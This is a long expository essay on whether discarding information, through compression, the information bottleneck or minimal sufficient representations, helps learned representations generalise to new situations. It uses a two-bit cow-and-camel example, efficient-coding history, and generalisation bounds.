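# Abstraction by discarding information: does lossy compression help learned representations generalise to new situations?

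## What counts as compression, abstraction and a new situation

In machine learning, a representation is the internal code that a system computes from its input before making a prediction. A network that sorts photographs turns millions of pixel values into a few hundred numbers and picks a label from those. Researchers have long disagreed about what makes a representation good. Some say it should be an abstraction, which discards most of the input and keeps what matters. They often add the stronger claim that discarding information is why an abstraction still works in situations unlike those in training. Researchers in a different tradition, efficient coding, prefer the code that conveys as much of the input as its limited capacity allows, and judge it by how well one could rebuild the input from it.

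Conklin defends the stronger claim in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay accompanying a 2026 conference paper on language models. He compares a code that keeps everything to a lookup table, and writes that "A lossy format is forced to abstract." The reasoning is that once a code drops details that are irrelevant to the task, inputs that play the same role end up close together, so a system can treat an unfamiliar input as it treats its neighbours. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) also describes abstraction as compression that keeps the distinctions relevant to behaviour, but adds that information theory can measure what a representation preserves and largely does not explain how concepts relate to each other or combine in reasoning.

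Whether lossy compression helps learned representations generalise depends a good deal on the meaning of "compression" and "new situation". Researchers use each term in at least three senses.

### Encoders, readouts and bits

X is the input and Z is the representation. The encoder computes Z from X, and the readout is a simple predictor that takes Z as its input. Experimenters often freeze an encoder after training and fit only a linear readout, called a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in Z. If a linear probe can separate cows from camels, Z holds that distinction in an easily usable form. If the probe fails, Z may have lost the distinction, or may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

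To say how much Z holds, one needs a unit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied the standard one. The entropy of a random quantity X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

the average surprise of its outcomes, in bits. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* illustrates it with coloured marbles. If four colours are equally likely, recording a draw takes 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, one can give the common colour a one-digit codeword and the rare ones three digits, and the average falls to 1.75 bits. No code that allows exact recovery can do better on average.

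Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells us about another. It is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once we know Z:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

Suppose we replace the marbles with objects of different shapes, draw one, and see only a black-and-white photograph of it. If there are four equally likely colours, the shape gives us 2 bits of information about the colour when each shape comes in only one colour, 1 bit when each shape comes in two equally likely colours, and none when shape and colour are independent.

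These quantities depend only on probabilities, so a bit about grass counts as much as a bit about a cow. Shannon stated that the meaning of a message is irrelevant to the engineering problem. I(X;Z) measures how much information an encoder kept, but not whether it kept the useful part.

Coding is lossless when the input can be recovered exactly, as in a zip file or a PNG image, and lossy when some of it is permanently lost. Conklin's example is a phone photograph that would take about 25 megabytes as a raw bitmap and takes about 3 as a JPEG. JPEG drops fine variations of colour that human eyes barely register, and MP3 drops sounds that human ears would miss. The designers of both formats chose what to drop to suit human senses. Conklin also points out that such a choice may not suit a different source, since an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably discard the only information in the signal.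 Most of the difficulty with lossy abstraction is that the information to discard is chosen to suit one use and cannot be recovered for another.

### A picture made of two bits

The standard example in this field is an image recogniser that fails on cows in unusual surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial recogniser correctly labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture but missed or poorly classified cows on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A network can then keep its training error low by classifying the landscape, but it fails on a cow standing on sand. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) mentions one remedy, a representation that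 removes the background colour.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) simplifies the problem further. Each "image" is a list of numbers with an animal part and a background part. The two parts agree 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, depending on the environment. The background signal has a hundred times the scale of the animal signal, so it is much easier to pick up.

An even smaller version is enough for most of the arguments that follow. Let an image consist of two bits. The object bit C is cow or camel, and the background bit S is grass or sand. Each value is equally likely, and the label to predict is the animal. The bits agree (cow with grass, camel with sand) in 90% of training images, which fixes how common each kind of image is:

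| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 45% | 5% |
| Camel | 5% | 45% |

How much does it cost to keep everything? Shannon's rule for two quantities is that their joint entropy equals the entropy of one plus the entropy of the other given the first:

H(C,S) = H(C) + H(S|C).

The two animals are equally likely, so H(C) is 1 bit. Given the animal, the background is split 90/10, so its conditional entropy is 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits. Encoding both therefore takes 1.469 bits per image, and encoding only the animal takes 1 bit. Dropping the background saves less than half a bit because the animal and background share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of mutual information. A code that kept only the background would also take 1 bit, and a readout on top of it would label 90% of training images correctly.

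We can call C a stable feature because its relation to the label is the same in every situation under consideration. S is an unstable feature, which predicts the label in training but may stop predicting it elsewhere, or predict the opposite.

### Three things called compression

In its most literal sense, compression means fewer bits. The mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and its representation Z is low, so knowing Z leaves much of the input undetermined. The information bottleneck uses this sense in a training objective that penalises bits about the input and rewards bits about the target. Other authors mean fewer dimensions, where Z has fewer coordinates than X or its values lie close to a flat subspace of lower dimension. Others mean tighter clusters, where the representations of inputs in the same class are close together relative to the distance between classes. The extreme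 form of this clustering, in the late layers of classifiers, is called neural collapse.

A representation can lose dimensions, form tighter clusters and lose information at the same time, but these changes don't always occur together. If each bit of the two-bit image is coded as 0 or 1, setting Z = 2C + S reduces the representation from two dimensions to one. Z still carries all 1.469 bits, because its four possible values (0, 1, 2 and 3) correspond to the four kinds of image. Setting Z = 100C + S instead puts one animal at 0 or 1 and the other at 100 or 101. These clusters are very tight compared with the distance between them, but Z still carries 1.469 bits. A linear probe could not read the background from either code, because no single cut-off separates the two backgrounds, but a more flexible readout could. Information can also be lost without forming tight clusters. If Z is the object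 bit plus a lot of random noise, it carries very little information about the input, and its clusters are spread out.

The gap between dimensions and bits is wider still for real-valued codes. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* notes that specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, so a representation with one coordinate is not necessarily small. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mutual information between a continuous input and the representation in a deterministic network is infinite, so any finite measurement must have another source, such as noise that the experimenter injects.

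Adilova and colleagues compared the mutual information between inputs and representations with how tightly the representations cluster. In a toy model, they placed representations around class centres and varied the spread produced by the encoder and the noise added to it. Mutual information fell when the spread shrank and also when the noise grew, but only the smaller spread gave tight clusters. They then trained around 500 networks of eight architectures on five image and text classification datasets, with noise in the representations to keep the mutual information finite. Networks with tighter clusters generally retained more information about the input, the opposite of what earlier work had suggested. But the relationship changed sign between training regimes, and they suspect that how well a network generalises drives both quantities. They also caution that estimates of mutual information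 in high-dimensional spaces depend heavily on the estimator. Even so, the toy model alone shows that one cannot infer from tighter clusters that a network has discarded information about its input.

### Three things called generalisation

The easiest test of generalisation uses new samples from the same distribution as the training data. In the two-bit example, 90% of the test images have matching backgrounds, as in training. A readout that follows the background therefore scores 90%, and its reliance on the background can go unnoticed.

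A harder test keeps the labels and changes the distribution. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. They then tested it on images of the same species from other days at those locations and from nine locations it had never seen. The error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

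They also cropped each picture to a box that human annotators had drawn around the animal, which discarded most of the background. The error fell to 19.56% at new locations and 8.14% at familiar ones, so it was still more than twice as high at new locations. Cropping also enlarges the animal, so the missing background may not account for the whole improvement.

The usual formal name for this kind of change is covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the distribution of labels given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Lowering the agreement between animal and background from 90% to 10% is an exact instance, since each kind of image changes in frequency but a cow on sand is still a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues ask for more than success after one such change. They score a predictor f by its worst case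 over a whole set of environments e,

R^OOD(f) = max over e of R^e(f),

where R^e(f) is the average loss in environment e. If the environments include every rate of agreement from 0 to 100%, a readout that follows the background has a worst-case error of 100%, and one that follows the animal has an error of zero.

The remaining test, transfer to new classes, changes the labels. Experimenters freeze the encoder and fit a new readout to classes that were absent from its training. For example, in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) train networks on 100 ImageNet classes and then fit probes on eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, aircraft and pets. Beery and colleagues had left recognising unseen species for later, as a separate problem.

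The literature calls both of the harder tests "out-of-distribution generalisation". Harun and colleagues use the phrase for new classes with a retrained probe, and note that the earlier work they compare themselves with uses it for the same classes with altered inputs. Narrower terms are also used inconsistently. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, uses "semantic shift" to mean that the training and test labels do not overlap at all, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses it to mean that the relation between input and label has changed. Two papers can therefore report opposite effects of compression on "out-of-distribution" performance without contradicting each other.

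The two-bit example shows how that can happen. The table gives the accuracy of the three obvious codes. For the new labels (grass or sand), a new readout is trained and tested on images in which animal and background agree 90% of the time.

| What Z keeps | Bits | Cow or camel, 90% agreement | Cow or camel, 10% agreement | New labels: grass or sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1.469 | 100% or 90% | 100% or 10% | 100% |
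| Object only | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Background only | 1 | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Where the table gives two figures, the result depends on which bit the readout follows. In this idealised case, the best readout on both bits would follow the animal, which always predicts the label correctly, so discarding the background would gain nothing. The case for discarding it is that real readouts learn from limited data, and the background may be the stronger signal, as it is by design in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. If Z contains only C, no readout can rely on the background, however misleading its training data.

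The same deletion hurts performance when the labels change. A readout that distinguishes grass from sand can use only the animal, so it reaches 90% only because animals and backgrounds are correlated. If they became independent, it would score 50%, and retraining the readout could not help, because the representation no longer contains information about the background.

This kind of harm can occur without new labels. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) keeps the distribution fixed and changes only the objective. Suppose one image is 60% likely to show a cow and another 99%. If the task is to name the more likely animal, a code can map both images to the same point. Log loss penalises a predictor according to the probability it gave to the true answer, so the two images then need different predictions, which a predictor cannot make from a frozen code that has merged them. In the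 experiments, predictors using such a code did worse under log loss than predictors with the full input or a fine-tuned encoder, and the shortfall closely tracked how much information about the label the code had lost. Classification accuracy did not reveal this shortfall, since a code built to keep only the more likely class matched the full input on accuracy but did worse on log loss.

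## Codes that rebuild the input and codes that keep only what matters

A code that has dropped information can fail as soon as the labels or the loss change, so anyone who recommends dropping it must expect a larger gain somewhere else. The expected gain is protection from misleading details. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Situations differ mostly in detail. A cow has the same build on a beach as in a pasture, while the background, the light and the camera change.
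2. A predictor that can read a detail may come to rely on it, if the detail went along with the label in training.
3. A detail that is absent from the representation cannot mislead the predictor.
4. So a code should drop whatever the target does not need.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims, and either could be false in a given domain. Physics gives one reason to believe that situations differ mostly in detail. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who reasoned that if a large-scale phenomenon is reproducible, the microscopic details that changed between runs must be irrelevant to predicting it. This argument covers only details that did change. In photographs of cows taken in pastures, the grass behind the cows hardly changes, so nothing in the photographs shows that it is irrelevant.

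A predictor that can read a detail may or may not learn to rely on it. The best readout of the two-bit image ignores the background, but only experiments can show how often real readouts fail to do so.

Step 3 is a matter of logic, because every readout gives the same answer for two images with the same code. The predictor is safe because the code stays the same when the detail changes, so this is what "absent" should mean. Mutual information between the code and the detail doesn't measure whether the code stays the same. In training, the object bit alone carries 0.531 bits about the background because the two are correlated, yet swapping the background cannot change the object bit.

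The conclusion also assumes that we can tell from the training data what is needed to predict the target. If some of the cows in those data are half hidden behind a fence, the grass around them helps to identify them. The grass is then needed to predict the target on those data, so step 4 would keep it.

Conklin gives a separate reason for discarding information, which is that it brings together inputs that play the same role. He supports this with the psychologist Roger Shepard's finding that the probability of treating two things as equivalent falls exponentially with the distance between them in a representation. But this benefit comes from distances, which an encoder can shorten without losing any information, as the code Z = 100C + S does for images of the same animal.

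### Efficient coding

Researchers in the efficient-coding tradition began with the senses, which would deliver far more information than a brain could use if every signal carried something new. Most signals are redundant, as Attneave (1954) showed with a guessing game in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*. He divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on the corner of a desk into 4,000 cells, each black, white or brown, and asked people to guess the colour of each cell in turn, trying again until they were right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors. His six subjects made between 13 and 26, mostly at edges and at the points where an edge changes direction. He estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, so at least 97.5% of it was redundant. He suggested that a major function of perception is to strip away some of this redundancy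 and describe the scene more compactly.

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) hypothesised that sensory relays, where one set of nerve fibres passes messages to the next, recode the messages so that redundancy falls while "comparatively little information is lost". He compared the result to a morning paper that does not report last night's sunset. Readers still assume that the sun set, because they know that papers leave such things out.

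Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres and two output fibres, each of which either fires or stays silent, so it fits the two-bit image exactly. There are 24 reversible ways to match the four possible inputs to the four possible outputs. His rule assigns the output with no impulses to the most common input, and the output in which both fibres fire to the rarest. If one fibre fires for camels and the other for sand, the average is one impulse per image. Under Barlow's rule, cow on grass could instead get no impulses, camel on sand an impulse in the second fibre, cow on sand an impulse in the first, and camel on grass an impulse in both. The average falls to 0.6 impulses per image, and the code still carries all 1.469 bits.

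In this new code, the first fibre signals that the animal and background do not match, and the second signals a camel. If we swap the outputs for the two rare images, the second fibre signals sand instead, and the average is still 0.6. The frequencies give no reason to prefer a fibre for the animal over one for the background, and efficient coding has no target that would favour either.

The founders of the tradition allowed a code to discard information. Attneave had a picture made of 19,600 cells, each black or white at random, so it held 19,600 bits. He wrote that if the picture were sofa upholstery, the receiver could simply be told to fill in the cells from any table of random numbers. All 19,600 bits would be lost, and a viewer would not mind. A textbook chapter from the Gershman Lab gives the modern version of the efficient coding principle, in which neural representations communicate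 information subject to resource constraints, such as the energy that extra neurons consume. When capacity is too small for the whole input, an efficient coder also has to discard something, and needs a rule for choosing what to discard.

### What squared error pays for

Rate-distortion theory, the standard account of lossy coding, supplies such a rule. One first chooses a distortion function d, which says how bad it is to get back x̂ when the input was x. The rate-distortion function is then the smallest number of bits that keeps the average distortion at or below a limit D:

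R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all codes with average d(x, x̂) ≤ D.

For real numbers, the most common measure of distortion is squared error. *Differential entropy*, a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, derives the number of bits needed to encode a Gaussian quantity with variance σ² so that the squared error is D. This takes ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits when D is less than σ², and none when D is σ² or more, because the receiver can then just assume the average.

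The best code for several independent Gaussian quantities follows a procedure called reverse water-filling, which sets a water level λ. Each quantity whose variance exceeds λ gets enough bits to bring its error down to λ, and the rest get no bits.

Suppose each image consists of two independent numbers. One is a nuisance, such as overall brightness, with variance 9. The other carries the label and has variance 1. Treating both as Gaussian, we get:

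| Water level λ | Bits for the nuisance | Bits for the label coordinate | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.58 | 1 | 0.5 |

At water level 1, the optimal code uses ½ log₂ 9 ≈ 1.58 bits for brightness and none for the label, so a readout from this code could only guess the label. The code still minimises total error, which is 2. Using the same 1.58 bits for the label coordinate instead would raise it to 9.11. With more bits available, the label coordinate does get some, but always 1.58 fewer than brightness.

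I(X;Z) is the same whichever coordinate gets the bits, so the distortion function determines which coordinates take priority. Squared error ranks them by variance, which depends on units. If we record the label coordinate on a scale ten times finer, its variance becomes 100, and at water level 9 the optimal code uses 1.74 bits for the label and none for brightness, although the images have not changed. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, conclude that an arbitrary distortion function amounts to "an arbitrary feature selection". In their example, speech, a good distortion function would have to reflect which parts of a sound matter to a listener. These depend on the auditory system and on what the listener heard early in life, so nobody can write the function down.

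Reconstruction can still be useful for prediction. If the coordinate that carries the label has the larger variance, a code that minimises squared error keeps that coordinate first. Experiments that compare reconstruction with other objectives partly test whether real images are like this.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues proposed to specify what matters by naming a second variable, Y. For a recording of speech, Y could be the transcript if the aim is to recognise words, or the speaker's identity if the aim is to recognise people. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, so there is a great deal to discard before any of the words go. The information bottleneck chooses the encoder that solves

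min I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term charges for every bit about the input, the second pays for every bit about the target, and β sets the price. In the two-bit image, with the animal as the target, the four obvious codes compare as follows (lower is better):

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1.469 | 1 | 0.97 | −0.53 |
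| Object only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Background only | 1 | 0.531 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0, information about the target has no weight, so the best encoder maps every input to a single point. A single point remains optimal for every β up to 1. Z gets information about Y only through X, so each bit about the target requires at least one bit about the input, and a weight of 1 or less on the target bit cannot outweigh the input bit. In this example, the object-only code is best for every β above 1, because keeping the background as well adds 0.469 bits about the input and no information about the animal. In the brightness example, the best code likewise keeps no information about the nuisance at any β, since the nuisance is independent of the label.

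Tishby and colleagues describe the other extreme, β → ∞, as a push towards arbitrarily detailed codes. TU Berlin's online textbook chapter *The Information Bottleneck* says more specifically that the solution converges to a minimal sufficient statistic, which this report calls a minimal sufficient representation. The code keeps all the detail needed to predict the target, and the small remaining penalty on bits about X still removes the rest.

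One can derive that representation directly. Since the encoder computes Z from X alone, Z cannot hold more information about Y than X does:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Z is sufficient if the two sides are equal. Merging two inputs, or giving them the same code, replaces their label probabilities p(y|x) with an average. This loses information about Y if the probabilities differ, so a sufficient code may merge only inputs with the same p(y|x). It need not merge any, so the raw input is itself sufficient. To make I(X;Z) as small as possible, we merge all the inputs we can, so that two inputs share a code exactly when they have the same p(y|x). Call this code Z*. Any other sufficient code keeps apart all the inputs that Z* keeps apart, so we can compute Z* from it, and it must carry at least as many bits about X. Z* is therefore both sufficient and minimal. In the two-bit image, Z* is the object bit.

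*When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on how brains represent probabilities, shows why both halves of the definition matter. Neuroscientists often test whether a population of neurons represents the probabilities of different causes of a stimulus by trying to decode those probabilities from the neurons' activity. But a flexible enough decoder could also recover them from a copy of the stimulus, so passing the test shows little unless the activity has lost the other information in the stimulus.

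*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) proves, under some conditions, that a sufficient representation is as insensitive as possible to nuisances if and only if it is minimal. A nuisance is something that affects the input but carries no information about the target. Brightness in the example above is a nuisance, but the background in the two-bit image isn't, because it shares 0.531 bits with the label. Backgrounds like that mislead predictors after a shift. The object-only code happens to avoid this problem because the animal bit alone determines the label.

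Exact minimal sufficiency may also save very little. If every photograph gives slightly different label probabilities, no two may share a code, and the encoder can merge nothing. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, gives the scarcity of exact minimal sufficient statistics as the reason for settling for a trade-off. With a finite β, the encoder can merge inputs whose label probabilities are merely close. Tishby and colleagues showed that the optimal encoder has the form

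p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. An input is likely to get a code if that code predicts nearly the same labels. The optimal encoder in rate-distortion theory has the same form, with the chosen distortion d in place of D. So the bottleneck is still a lossy code with a distortion measure, but the measure now follows from the joint distribution of X and Y. Tishby and colleagues assume that this distribution is known. In practice one estimates it from training data, and "relevant" then means relevant to Y in training.

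### Where relevance comes from

The bottleneck does not specify Y, so someone or something has to choose it. In *The deterministic information bottleneck*, which describes a variant whose encoders involve no randomness, Strouse and Schwab (2016) write that compression "fundamentally involves a decision about what is relevant". Researchers disagree about whether that decision always reflects a goal.

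Millidge defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries of a system, and judges it by how well it answers a chosen set of questions. A physicist who models a block on a frictionless plane keeps a few numbers, such as mass, angle and velocity, and ignores trillions of atoms. This abstraction is good for questions about the block's motion but useless for questions about its temperature. To score an abstraction, Millidge takes the highest-entropy distribution consistent with the summaries, which amounts to assuming nothing else about the system. The abstraction's "leakiness" is the divergence between this distribution's answers and the true ones.

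Suppose an abstraction of cow pictures keeps only which animal is present. It has no leak on queries about the animal. For queries about the background, it assigns equal probability to grass and sand, although 90% of the cow pictures in training show grass, so the leak is 0.531 bits. The average leak depends on the mix of queries, and is about 0.05 bits if one query in ten concerns the background.

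The forum post *No Abstraction Without a Goal* makes a stronger claim, that any condensation of information treats what it omits as less relevant to some goal. In its example, a scout reports the number of bombers in the enemy's hangar but leaves out the bluejays, because the general wants to win a war. Several commenters found the claim tautological. A function can shorten its input without serving anyone, and if one may always invent a goal to fit what the function keeps, the claim rules nothing out. The post's author replied with a weaker claim, that an abstraction found in a system shaped by some optimising process is evidence about what the process favours. That is more plausible, but it does not tell a designer what to keep.

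The main rival view defines abstractions without reference to a goal. The researcher John Wentworth has argued for "natural abstractions", summaries that carry whatever information about a system remains relevant far away from it. One commenter defended this view against the scout example by arguing that the number of bombers helps to predict who will control the land and what will be left standing, and therefore many distant things, while bluejays affect very little. Another pointed out that two photographs of the same scene tend to match in their large differences in brightness but not in the smallest ones, regardless of what anyone wants from them. The author answered that predicting distant things is itself a goal that natural selection tends to favour. Millidge also allows, more speculatively, that some abstractions may serve many queries at once, because processes with many random interacting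 parts tend to preserve a few quantities and lose information about the rest.

This dispute matters less to the argument about discarding than it seems to. Neither view gives much reason to keep molecular motion or the last digit of a pixel value. Grass, however, persists, and it carries information about rainfall, soil and what else lives nearby. A code that kept whatever remains predictive at a distance would therefore keep the background along with the cow. The case for deleting the background depends on having a task that needs only the animal.

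A third view is that the breadth of the data determines which details are relevant. Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, argue that a code of fixed capacity must drop fine distinctions as it covers a wider range of things. In their example, a representation of the animals on Earth stops separating whales from dolphins when it is extended to animals from many planets. They formalise this with the renormalisation group, a method from statistical physics that repeatedly blurs a system's small-scale detail and rescales what is left to find the properties that survive.

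A representation, in their account, is a probability distribution over n features that are each on or off, ordered from coarse to fine. Each act of zooming out has three parts:

1. Add a new coarsest feature, on or off with equal probability and independent of all the others.
2. Shift some probability to the state in which every feature is off, by the amount that will keep the total entropy constant.
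3. Drop the finest feature.

Repeating this takes all starting distributions with the same entropy to the same limit. The limit comes from the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−gm), where m is the position of the finest feature that is on and g is a constant. They call the limit absolutely abstract because it contains no information about what the data were about; all of that information is in the connections that turn a code back into an image.

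They tested the prediction on deep belief networks, an older kind of generative network trained one layer at a time, and on autoencoders, which squeeze an input through a narrow layer and rebuild it. They broadened the training data from handwritten 2s to all digits, then added letters and pictures of clothing and, for some of the belief networks, photographs. In the autoencoders, the distribution of codes moved towards the predicted limit with more depth and with broader data. The same was generally true in the belief networks, but at a fixed depth the distribution moved closer to the limit at first and then away from it as the data kept broadening. Adding photographs made the code of one belief network collapse.

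These experiments compare the statistics of codes with a formula, but do not test whether a readout performs better in a new situation. The limit also depends on the assumption that each widening of the data adds a coarse feature unrelated to the old ones. Still, because autoencoders are trained to rebuild their input, the result suggests that reconstruction can also produce a kind of abstraction if capacity is limited and the data are broad. By the rate-distortion argument, the code would first lose the details whose loss adds least to squared error, and some of those may carry information about the label.

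### Discarding as a bet on future tasks

Even if a code for a known target should discard irrelevant information, there is a case for keeping it, because future targets are unknown. Barlow made this argument about animals in 1961. When an animal learns, he wrote, it "does not act upon a predetermined feature of the sensory input". It has to find out which sensory patterns go with rewards and punishments, and it couldn't do so if a relay had already deleted those patterns. A code that reduces redundancy keeps them and makes the search easier, because it sorts messages by how often they occur. A rat that runs a maze once a day could look for the cue to the correct turning among patterns that also occur about once a day. Barlow conceded that such a code would hinder some tasks, such as controlling the pupil, which requires the average brightness that the code tends to subtract.

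He contrasted this with what he called the password hypothesis, in which relays detect a few key stimuli and discard most of the rest. His example was the frog, which snaps at small moving objects and dives away from large ones. An early study had found no evidence that frogs learn new visual reactions, and parts of the frog's visual system seemed to respond specifically to the kind of object it snaps at. Conklin gives similar examples from nature: a giant clam that distinguishes only movement from no movement, and vervet monkeys whose alarm calls sort predators into eagles, snakes and leopards. Heavy discarding suits these cases because the task is the same every time. If the task changes, even the scout's bluejays could matter. One commenter on *No Abstraction Without a Goal* noted that an army whose supply train comes under attack may want to know what wildlife there is to hunt.

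A small calculation shows what the bet depends on. Suppose that animal and background become independent after a shift. With probability q, the next task is to name the background, and a new readout trains on images from the new situation. Otherwise the task is still to name the animal, with the old readout. Let r be the probability that the old readout, if it could see both bits, had learned to follow the background. A code with both bits then scores 100% on the new task, and on the old one 50% or 100%, depending on what the readout follows. The object-only code scores 50% on the new task and 100% on the old one. Discarding gives the higher average score if

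r(1 − q) > q.

If one task in four is new, discarding the background is worthwhile only when readouts would otherwise rely on it more than a third of the time. If half or more of the tasks are new, discarding it is never worthwhile. If the system has only one permanent task, any risk of relying on the background justifies discarding it. The calculation also assumes that the code is the only surviving copy of the input. An engineer who has stored the original images can encode them again for a new task, but an animal cannot re-encode yesterday's retinal signals.

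Forty years after his 1961 paper, Barlow (2001) gave up the emphasis on compression in *Redundancy reduction revisited*. He now thought that the brain should keep as much information as possible, in a form that makes its statistical structure explicit, and that the best code "depends enormously on the use that is to be made of it". One reason was that capacity seems to grow between the eyes and the cortex, since about two million fibres leave the two human eyes but the first visual area of the cortex alone has around a billion neurons. The other was that compact codes make it hard to learn how often things happen. Ten on-off elements are enough to give 1,024 inputs different codes, but each element is then active for hundreds of inputs, so its activity doesn't show how often any one of them occurs. In a simple model, reliable counting took roughly as many elements as there were inputs.

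This suggests a way to get some of the protection without losing information. Barlow observed that early vision often seems to reject slow changes and broad patches of brightness, but in many cases only moves them to other fibres, where they no longer interfere with detecting fine patterns. A code could separate the background from the animal in the same way. A later task could still use the background, and the animal would be easier for a readout to pick out, although that readout could still use the background too.

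## Theorems in which discarding information helps

Barlow came to prefer a code that keeps the background but separates it from the animal, but such a code loses one benefit of discarding the background. When a code merges many inputs, each of its values appears more often in the training data, so a readout needs fewer examples to learn which label goes with each value. Several theorems formalise this as a bound on error for new samples from the training distribution. Theorems about new situations need further assumptions.

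### New samples from the same distribution

To apply the information bottleneck in practice, one usually counts how often each combination of input and label occurs in a sample and treats those frequencies as the true probabilities. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, asked how far this can mislead. They assumed m independent examples from a single distribution over finitely many inputs and labels. They then compared the information that a code appears to carry about the label in the sample with the information it really carries. If someone fixes the code before looking at the sample, the difference is at most of order

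K log m / √m,

where K is the number of values the code can take. The number of possible inputs, which may be enormous, does not enter.

If the same sample also serves to choose the code, the leading term of the bound is proportional to

log m · √(K · I(X;Z) / m).

The bound is tighter when the code keeps fewer bits about the input. If the code is independent of the input, its apparent and true information about the label are both zero, so there is no gap between them.

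This result bounds the error in an estimate of information, not a classifier's error rate. Shamir and colleagues connect the two only for tasks such as sorting documents by topic, where each document contains many words that are evidence for one label. If the topics are equally common, a code that keeps half the relevant information needs documents about twice as long to reach a similar bound on classification errors.

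The bound also contains a constant larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest input, as *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) points out. The bound therefore becomes informative only when the sample is large enough to contain practically every possible input several times. No collection of photographs is nearly that large, and a sample that was would leave almost no new inputs to generalise to.

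Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also proved a bound on error itself, for tasks with two labels and a code fixed in advance. Training error and true error differ by less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples reaches

(2^(6H(Z)/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where H(Z) is the entropy of whatever the readout receives. Each bit that the code drops divides the first term by 2^(6/ε), so the benefit of compression is exponential. The numbers are still hopeless. For a code of 1 bit and an ε of 0.1, the formula asks for about 10²⁰ examples.

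The exponential dependence on 1/ε is real, not the result of a loose proof. Suppose that one value of the code has a probability of 99%, and that more than 2⁹⁰ other values share the remaining 1% equally. The code is short on average, with an entropy of only 1 bit. But to guarantee an error below half a percent, with no further assumptions about the labels, a learner would have to see at least half of the rare values, which are far too many to learn one by one.

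Their other result weakens the case for compression more. So far the code was fixed in advance, but a neural network learns its encoder from the same examples as its readout. Such an encoder could output 0 for every cow photograph in the training set, 1 for every camel photograph, and an arbitrary choice of 0 or 1 for any other photograph. This code has 1 bit and predicts the training labels perfectly, so it is a minimal sufficient representation on the training sample, but it may be useless on new photographs. This can happen because limiting the number of bits in Z does not limit how complicated the rule for computing Z can be.

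Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, added a term for that rule. For an encoder φ learned from a training set S of n examples, their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is roughly

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n).

I(X;Z|Y) is the information the code carries about the input beyond what the label accounts for. I(φ;S) is the information the encoder carries about its training set. For the memorising encoder, I(X;Z|Y) is at most 1 bit because the code has at most 1 bit, but I(φ;S) is large because the encoder depends on the training set. For an encoder fixed in advance, I(φ;S) is zero.

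In the two-bit image with 90% agreement, I(X;Z|Y) is 0.469 bits for a code that keeps both bits and zero for the object-only code. If both encoders are fixed in advance, keeping the background raises the bound by about 21%, ignoring constants. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe compression as one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one. In their experiments on a range of architectures, estimates of the two terms predicted the measured gap well.

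*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) disputes this theorem, arguing that the bound depends on the entropies H(Z|Y) and H(φ) rather than on mutual information. For a deterministic encoder, H(Z|Y) equals I(X;Z|Y) because the input determines the code. But replacing I(φ;S) with H(φ) can change the bound a great deal, because H(φ) includes all the randomness that training adds to the encoder's weights, even when it is unrelated to the examples.

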